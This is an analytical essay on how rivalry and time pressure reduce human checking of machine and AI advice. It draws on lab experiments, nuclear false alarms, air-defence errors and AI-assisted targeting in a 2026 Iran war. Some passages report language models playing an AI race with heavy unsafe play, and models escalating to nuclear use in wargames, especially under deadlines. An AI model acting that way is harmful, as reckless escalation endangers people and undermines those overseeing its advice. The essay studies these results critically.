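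Exploratory results like this one are weaker evidence than results from planned tests. When there is no real effect, a single planned test still has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data may have considered many possibilities, even if they report only a few. The copying result also weakens in a model that allows some pairs to be generally riskier than others. In that model, the rival's move raises the odds by only about a third, and the result just misses significance (p = 0.057).

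The evidence about falling behind is even weaker. The table shows how the estimated effect of being one step further ahead changes with the statistical model. A negative number means that players who are further ahead choose Unsafe less often, which is what the paper's title implies.

| Model | Effect of being ahead (log-odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Past moves and race position entered separately | +0.11 | below 0.1 |
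| Same, plus the player's first move | +0.07 | not significant |
| Effect of position allowed to depend on past moves | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Same, plus the player's first move | −0.30 | 0.048 |
| Effect of position allowed to depend on past moves, with differences between pairs | −0.29 | 0.06 |

Only one of the five estimates is significant, and only barely. The three negative estimates apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients in the significant model add up to a positive effect of about 0.17, meaning that being further ahead went with more Unsafe play.

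The models may also fail to detect a real effect of falling behind. Players who like taking risks get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so leaders can look reckless even if being in the lead makes people more careful. To separate the effect of position from players' taste for risk, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random.

Even if the effect is real, it might not come from a fear of losing. In this race, a player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe earns an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. Outside the laboratory, a company in last place usually still faces the consequences of an accident it causes.

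Earlier experiments with investors give the idea better support. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, studied 657 finance professionals and 432 students making investment decisions. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see their rank or when their pay depended on it. Students did so only when their pay depended on rank. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019), publicly announcing the winners or losers made little further difference to professionals, because those who trailed were already taking more risk for the sake of their self-image. Rivalry can therefore affect people even when losing costs them no money. But investing in a riskier asset differs from skipping a check, because an investor may know exactly how much risk they are taking.

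### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human data from the original experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. The team also refitted the original statistical model and got almost identical coefficients, which confirms the calculation but doesn't repeat the experiment with new people.

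Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the rate for people was 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human rate at 54%, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by their sequence of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

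A rival's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It responded to risk far more strongly than people did.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, as the falling-behind account predicts. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because playing Unsafe had put the leading players ahead.

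A model may make moves in the race without understanding it. The team tested comprehension on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore a poor substitute for experiments on people, but they suggest that a company that lets AI agents make competitive decisions could get very different behaviour depending on the model it picks.

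### Adding and removing the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't measure the total effect of competition, because every participant had a rival. People might have chosen Unsafe fairly often without a rival, because it paid more in every round. The experiment also didn't involve checking AI advice. Participants could see on the screen which option was dangerous, whereas someone who approves bad advice without checking it may not know that it is bad.

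*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) bears more directly on checking. In the experiment, 260 students saw grids of 25 hidden tiles and guessed whether most were yellow or blue. They could uncover one tile a second for as long as they liked before guessing. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others competed against the recorded play of an earlier student and earned nothing for a grid if that student had already guessed it correctly.

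Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by seven percentage points. They had no time limit of their own, because the game lasted until they had finished the same grids as their rival, so rivalry alone made them examine less evidence. The tests were planned, so the result is much stronger evidence than the patterns in the AI race.

In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They could have beaten their rival without losing accuracy by solving the problems faster. Instead, they uncovered about three fewer tiles and showed no sign of working faster.

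Looking at less evidence can be the right response to a careful rival, who will probably be correct and take the point. Tiokhin and Derex calculate that the best response to a careless rival is usually to look at more evidence, because such a rival often guesses wrong and leaves the point available to someone who takes longer. Copying a competitor who skips checks would then be a mistake, at least where a late correct answer still earns the full reward.

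Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, found a larger drop in a game where people sampled the possible payoffs of two options before choosing one. When people played against a rival, the first to stop sampling chose an option and the other player got the one left. Among 277 online participants, the average number of samples fell from about 14 for people playing alone to about four for those with a rival. In an earlier version of the game, described by Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues in *Rivals in the dark*, the median fell from 18 to one.

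Frey also varied how much a short search could mislead people. In some games, one option looked slightly better most of the time but occasionally produced a huge loss. People who took only a few samples would usually miss the loss and favor the wrong option. Those with a rival sampled no more in these games than in the harmless ones. This is worrying for AI advice that is nearly always right but very occasionally disastrous, because a quick check will rarely reveal the problem.

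Participants said, on average, that getting the better option mattered more to them than choosing first. Their mean answer was about 30 on a scale from 0 (getting the better option matters more) to 100 (choosing first matters more). Frey argues that a brief search may even have been efficient, given the time that sampling took. But some of that time was due to the experiment's design, which made paired players wait for each other between samples.

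Competition can also make people rely less on an AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two preregistered trials in which people wrote short stories or product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Some participants competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original work. Others earned a bonus if their work met a quality standard, however many people met it. Competitors with the assistant still used it but copied less of its text word for word than the others did.

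Rivals in these trials gained by being different, and writers who accept the AI's draft will probably resemble each other. The incentive to be different is absent when the prize goes to whoever acts first. Rewriting a sentence also doesn't test whether it is true. Finally, the competitors were aiming for originality as well as trying to beat others, so the trials changed two things at once.

### The missing experiment

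None of these experiments varies both rivalry and the time available while people decide whether to check AI advice. One that did could use four groups:

| | Enough time to check | Too little time to check |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | Baseline | Effect of haste alone |
| Rival | Effect of rivalry alone | Effect of both |

Participants would receive AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and a file of evidence that could expose the error. The experimenters would first measure how long people take to check a case properly without a deadline. If that took two minutes, one condition might allow four minutes and the other one minute. Each time limit would be tested with and without a rival, making four groups. In the groups with a rival, the first correct answer would win a prize. Average pay should be the same in all four groups, so that the effect of rivalry isn't confused with the effect of higher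 stakes.

The file should stay closed until the participant clicks on it, so that experimenters can record whether people opened it and for how long, instead of inferring this from their final answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance. All three are worth recording here, because someone may doubt the advice but not check it, or check it and still accept an error.

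Suppose, for illustration, that people with enough time open the file in 80% of cases without a rival and 50% with one, while people with too little time open it in 30% and 25%. Rivalry would then reduce checking by 30 percentage points in the first group and by five in the second. A shared rule against rushing could restore much of the checking lost in the first group. Removing the rival would do little for the second group, who would need a longer decision window or a faster way to check.

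The same set-up could test the two exploratory findings from the AI race. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would show whether falling behind makes people stop checking. To test whether players copy their rivals, the experimenters could use recordings of earlier participants as rivals, as Tiokhin and Derex did, and randomly assign each player a rival who did or didn't open the file. They could also vary the penalty for a wrong answer, since the race models predict that people will keep checking if the penalty is large enough.

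By a rough calculation, such an experiment would need about 3,100 people, each making a single decision, to show that the effect of rivalry differs by 10 percentage points between the two time limits. Having each person judge many cases would reduce that number, but would also give them time to learn how often the AI is wrong.

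## Nuclear alarms and air defence: decisions in minutes

Outside the laboratory, missile warning is the clearest example of people being forced to decide quickly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that a missile fired from Soviet territory would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine could have arrived sooner.

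The best-documented cases predate modern AI, but they are still relevant because in each one people had only minutes to decide whether to trust a computer's output or a colleague's reading of it.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American satellites detected the heat of a missile launch, and radars then tracked the missile. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, which analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts. Those posts also received some of the satellite and radar data directly, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor readings.

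NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed the events from declassified documents for the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later, a display at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The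 alert lasted 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

Podvig is less impressed, because if everyone knew that the data were wrong, he sees no good reason for officers at the Pentagon to have convened a conference call and, ten minutes later, upgraded it to one for more senior commanders. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missile warnings recurred and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC kept them on alert for another 13 minutes after the participants in a conference had concluded that there was no attack.

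The instructions explain part of this. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data, a check that had always been quick.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because software simulating a Soviet attack for a test had somehow fed the live display, so officers saw a plausible attack instead of random twos. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, which a White House military aide forwarded (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, and a conference judged the alarm false in less than six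 minutes.

Other accounts are less reassuring. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, retelling what the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him. An aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Elsewhere, the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's timings. Brown was responsible for the system he was defending, so his memo may make the response look more orderly than it was.

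### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow whose staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

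Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he expected an American attack to begin with a massive strike, not five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellites and that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. But radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so at first the lack of a detection was weak evidence. His reasoning didn't come from the computer, so it counts as verification, but it was a weaker check than a second sensor that could already have detected any missiles.

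In an earlier article for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig argues that the popular story of Petrov preventing a nuclear war single-handedly rests on a misunderstanding of the Soviet system. The computer passed such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels of command would have assessed this one. The Soviet Union had also built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On a warning alone, its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare for retaliation. They would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig is confident of this, although the article he wrote with Forden and Postol had called the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

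Petrov also believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for flaws in the hardware. An officer who expects to be blamed in this way has a reason to pass the machine's warning to superiors without comment.

### The Vincennes: good data, misread

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis radar and computer system had accurately tracked the aircraft as it climbed along a civilian air corridor.

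The crew came to believe that the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. One operator had briefly picked up a military identification code, possibly from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. A second operator repeatedly reported that the airliner was losing height, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching couldn't show altitude.

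The captain decided to fire just over seven minutes after the aircraft was detected. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while he was also fighting small Iranian boats. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

That was too short to establish what the aircraft was, but reading its altitude would have taken seconds, so haste explains only part of the failure. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject data that don't fit. The crew had received warnings of a possible attack that holiday weekend. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

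Knowing the correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. Both supported the captain's decision, and both were judging their own country's armed forces. Whichever view is right, the case is poor evidence for relying less on machines, because a system could have warned the captain that the spoken reports contradicted the radar track when his officers didn't.

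### Patriot and the arithmetic of rare targets

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Its software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suited defence against a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were nine threatening ballistic missiles and some 41,000 allied flights. If the computer had misclassified one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have produced about as many false targets as real ones.

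Patriot did better than that, mistakenly shooting down about one flight in 20,000. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that those mistakes were two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. An operator could have watched the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still have had good reason to doubt it when it recommended firing.

Hawley, an Army researcher, traces the operators' trust in Patriot to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't cover the problem. The Patriot community instead encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Army investigators criticised training built on rote drills.

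The independent checks were also poor. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly, and a battery might have only a weak link to its own headquarters. The Register (2004) reports a British finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked equipment that could have helped identify it. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified and its public summary gives no decision times, so we can't tell from the summary whether a sceptical crew could have checked before firing. But the Army had trained its crews to approve the computer's choice, which would have encouraged them to do so without checking, however much time they had.

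### Why some checks worked

| Case | Cause of the error | Was there time to check? | Did people check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on the live display | Yes | Yes, against the sensors |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | Yes | Yes, while bomber crews started their engines |
| Petrov, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Some | Yes, mostly by reasoning |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | People misreading good data | For the altitude, yes | No |
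| Patriot, 2003 | Software misclassifying aircraft | Not public | Training discouraged it |

In the American alarms, officers had evidence that had reached them by another route. A simple calculation shows how much this is worth. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1% of other days. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack are

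$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx \frac{1}{100}$$

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, the odds rise to about even. If it shows nothing, they fall back to about 1 in 10,000. But if both alarms have the same cause, the second adds no evidence. In 1979, for example, the Pentagon's display could not confirm SAC's because both showed the same test data.

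An AI that merged all the sensors into one assessment could remove this protection. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if officers had seen a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a row of strange numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its assessment. AI errors may also be more coherent than the random twos of 1980, and so harder to spot, as the simulated attack was in 1979. Officers would need to see the raw sensor data as well as the AI's summary.

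Prior expectations are a less dependable safeguard, since they helped Petrov but misled the crew of the *Vincennes*. Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers who had learned to dismiss strange data might not recognise a real attack if its first signs looked strange too.

Waiting can also be a check, if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat conference and ended it five minutes later, when further tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980) reported this to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

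Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 served a similar purpose, because it protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. Such precautions carry their own risk if the other side sees them and responds. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

### What the famous cases leave out

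People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, but most warnings are routine. In the 18 months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day. Another 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Only four led to a conference of more senior officers, and none reached the level that would have brought in the president. (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth senior conference, on 6 June, which Podvig thinks is a mistake.)

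This record is encouraging, but it can't show that the checks were reliable enough. Four successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 50% per alarm, and 147 with a rate of up to about 2%. If a failure had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so any surviving record would contain only successes, however unreliable the checks were.

The air-defence cases have the opposite bias, because investigators write long reports about aircraft that crews shot down by mistake and seldom about the ones they correctly left alone. The nuclear cases may therefore make human checking look better than it is, while the air-defence cases may make it look worse.

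The American alarms also came at fairly favourable moments. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that one of them might have ended worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. NORAD fixed the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but false reports were still occurring when the GAO reviewed the system again in 1985.

### Experiments with AI in security decisions

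*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, comes closest to testing whether people check AI advice in such settings. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system might make operators trust it more without making them better at judging it. But the participants were members of the public, not responsible for anyone's life, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trained officers.

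Two other well-known studies don't involve people checking AI advice. In one of them, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and separately had language models simulate the players. The models broadly agreed with the experts but chose some different actions, and could be more aggressive. Because the models replaced the human players rather than advising them, the study can't show whether an expert would have caught a reckless recommendation.

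In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers against one another, with no human players. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the 21 games. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a model may treat a game differently from a real crisis. Still, the result matters for step 6 of the argument from haste, because the same shortage of time that keeps leaders from checking an AI's advice may also make the advice more aggressive.

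### Ways to lengthen the window

The most dependable remedy is to have enough submarines and missiles to retaliate even after a first strike. A leader can then wait for proof of an attack, so a false alarm can't start a war on its own, even if everyone in the warning system believes it. In Podvig's account, this was the Soviet approach, and it protected against Petrov's false alarm more reliably than Petrov's own judgment could.

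Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that US planners under Carter and Reagan added options to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack or while under attack. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that this weakened earlier requirements to confirm an attack first. Such options allow land-based missiles to be launched before they are destroyed in their silos, but leave only minutes to decide. The time pressure therefore comes partly from policy and partly from the flight time of incoming missiles.

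The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automated system that could order retaliation if nuclear weapons had exploded and it had lost contact with the leadership. In principle, leaders who know that retaliation is assured have less reason to hurry. But the system left the final launch to a few people in a bunker, which made Blair uneasy.

Better sensors have also given people more time to decide. Early American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and satellites raised this to between 25 and 30. AI might add more by recognising a launch sooner or spotting preparations for one. It could also compare sensor readings faster than people can, which would leave more of the existing warning time for judgement.

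Earlier warnings usually rest on weaker evidence. The Soviet Union installed its satellites to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, and the new system produced the alarm that Petrov had to judge. Its designers later added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause false readings from both angles at once. Extra minutes help only if officers use them to wait for such confirmation. If commanders act on the first AI warning, earlier detection makes them decide sooner, with less information. AI could also shorten the time for a decision if it became good at finding submarines and mobile missiles, because a country that could no longer count on its forces surviving an attack would have more reason to launch quickly.

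In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement usefully rules out handing the final decision to a machine, but it doesn't cover how AI may analyse warnings or what a leader must verify before deciding. A president could approve a launch within three minutes, with an AI's assessment as the only evidence, and still comply with it.

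## AI-assisted military targeting

An officer judging a nuclear alarm has a few minutes to make one decision. Officers running a bombing campaign may have to approve hundreds of strikes a day, many of them on buildings that could be struck a week later instead. If these officers lack time to check, the cause is more likely to be the number of decisions than the deadline for any one of them.

The main recent example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to find possible targets and plan strikes. On the first morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name and counts 123 children among those killed.

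### From nomination to approval

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, plans its strikes in stages. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* takes its outline of them from the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and "no-strike" lists of places such as schools.
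3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that will carry it out.

The lawyer in step 4 is one of several checks. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the United States has compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Target vetting also tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this procedure is optional. The commander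 makes the final decision.

The customary laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military (Human Rights Watch, 2026), so a signature alone is not enough. People can disagree about how much checking is feasible when time is short. There may be no time to finish a check before a missile launcher drives away, but a building stays in place, so that excuse rarely applies to it.

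Most of these checks add little if they rely on the same database entry. If the entry lists a site as a naval base, the lawyer, the weaponeer and the commander will all judge the strike on that basis. Similarly, the two displays in NORAD's 1979 alarm couldn't confirm each other because both showed the same test data.

Maven speeds up the work around these judgements. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces, starting with drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that the data company Palantir later built. AI models find possible targets in video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each. The platform combines these with radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. It also ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike a target, and lets the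 user order the strike and watch the result. During the Iran campaign, Anthropic's language model Claude helped users search and summarise the material.

Albergotti writes that Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. This mainly shortens steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. Maven can also make checking faster, because a reviewer no longer has to visit several terminals to compare sources. CSIS argues that the platform speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour.

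CSIS's evidence is mostly about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't cover how many of the targets were correct, and the smaller cell has far fewer people who might notice a wrong one.

### How much time the pace leaves

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says that language models make targeting another five times faster. Starting from just under 100 targets a day, a tenfold increase gives about 1,000, and a further fivefold increase gives up to 5,000.

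Actual strikes were slower after the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If approvals continue around the clock, each pace leaves this much time per target:

| Targets a day | One approver | Twenty approvers on duty at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours |
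| 340 | 4 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

Keeping twenty approvers on duty day and night takes sixty people working eight-hour shifts. If an intelligence analyst and a lawyer must each review every target, the total doubles to 120.

The 5,000 figure measures how fast staff could process targets, not how many were struck. Staff may process a target that nobody ever attacks, or one that waits on a list for years. The table counts only review time on the day of the strike, so it exaggerates the time pressure on fixed targets. If the same twenty approvers had spent 48 hours before the war reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had 58 minutes for each. The table fits the weeks after the first day better, when, according to Klare, Maven could use damage reports to produce new target lists within minutes.

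How much time people have to analyse each target also depends on how commanders use the time that software saves. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target took 100 minutes of work, three of them analysis, and software cuts the collecting to two minutes. A team could then process 20 times as many targets with three minutes of analysis each, or the same number as before with 98 minutes each.

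Steven Feldstein, a former US official, believes commanders have mostly taken the first option. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school at Minab stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the fence separating the school from the base was put up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

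In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

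This may be partly because few people were responsible for such sites. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database and had focused more on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts.

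The Pentagon then sought to cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian deaths. In March 2025, CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, cited press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close two offices that did this work. One was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had created by law. The administration needs Congress to reverse that requirement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Having fewer specialists may have left fewer people to question the target list, though the 2019 note shows that someone had already spotted the school.

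In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. CNN later reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. A source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said, "It was obviously old info."

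Maven's contribution is harder to establish. Klare writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably already on the list the United States had built over decades.

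These accounts would be consistent if Maven took the site from the old records and helped planners rank it among the others. In that case, people made the original mistake, and Maven's recommendation was not evidence that the building was still military.

### Too little time, or time that nobody used

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Chennamkulath summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the findings described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. A UN fact-finding mission reached its own conclusions in September, as reported by Keaten (2026), in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The main accounts differ on whether time was the problem:

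| Account | Basis | Main explanation | Was there time to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed the changes to the site | Yes, a review of 24 to 48 hours |
| Defense One, March | Interpretation of preliminary findings | Targeting moved faster than validation | No |
| CNN, July | Unnamed sources | Commanders bypassed warnings in a rush | Probably, but they chose speed |
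| Bloomberg, via Chennamkulath, September | Officials familiar with the inquiry | Bad data, short timelines and reliance on AI | Less than usual |
| UN mission, via Keaten, September | Independent investigation | The school was "clearly identifiable" | Not the main issue |

The people responsible failed to validate the data, and Defense One infers that speed had overwhelmed them. That is possible, but people also fail to validate data when they have plenty of time. The entry had been wrong for about a decade. A campaign at a tenth of the pace could still have hit the school if its planners had used that entry and ignored the same warnings.

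Albergotti's account better explains the age of the mistake, but it was published before much of the evidence emerged. It says that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, but CNN later reported that the databases had given them one. Both reports also rely on unnamed sources who may have something to protect. Central Command looks better if the intelligence agency is at fault, the agency looks better if commanders ignored its warnings, and supporters of Maven have an interest in blaming people rather than AI.

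The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The finding is about the attack rather than the software, but it implies that a competent look at the site would have revealed a school. The mission made the same finding about a strike that day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

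The haste here seems to have been a choice, because the United States decided when to start the war and the building couldn't move. Planners could have left one doubtful site off the first day's list until someone had looked at a recent image. The argument for hitting everything at once in a surprise attack is that any weapon it misses can fire back. That is a good reason to strike known missile batteries immediately, but a weaker one for striking a site whose record was years old. It also doesn't explain why nobody corrected the record before the war.

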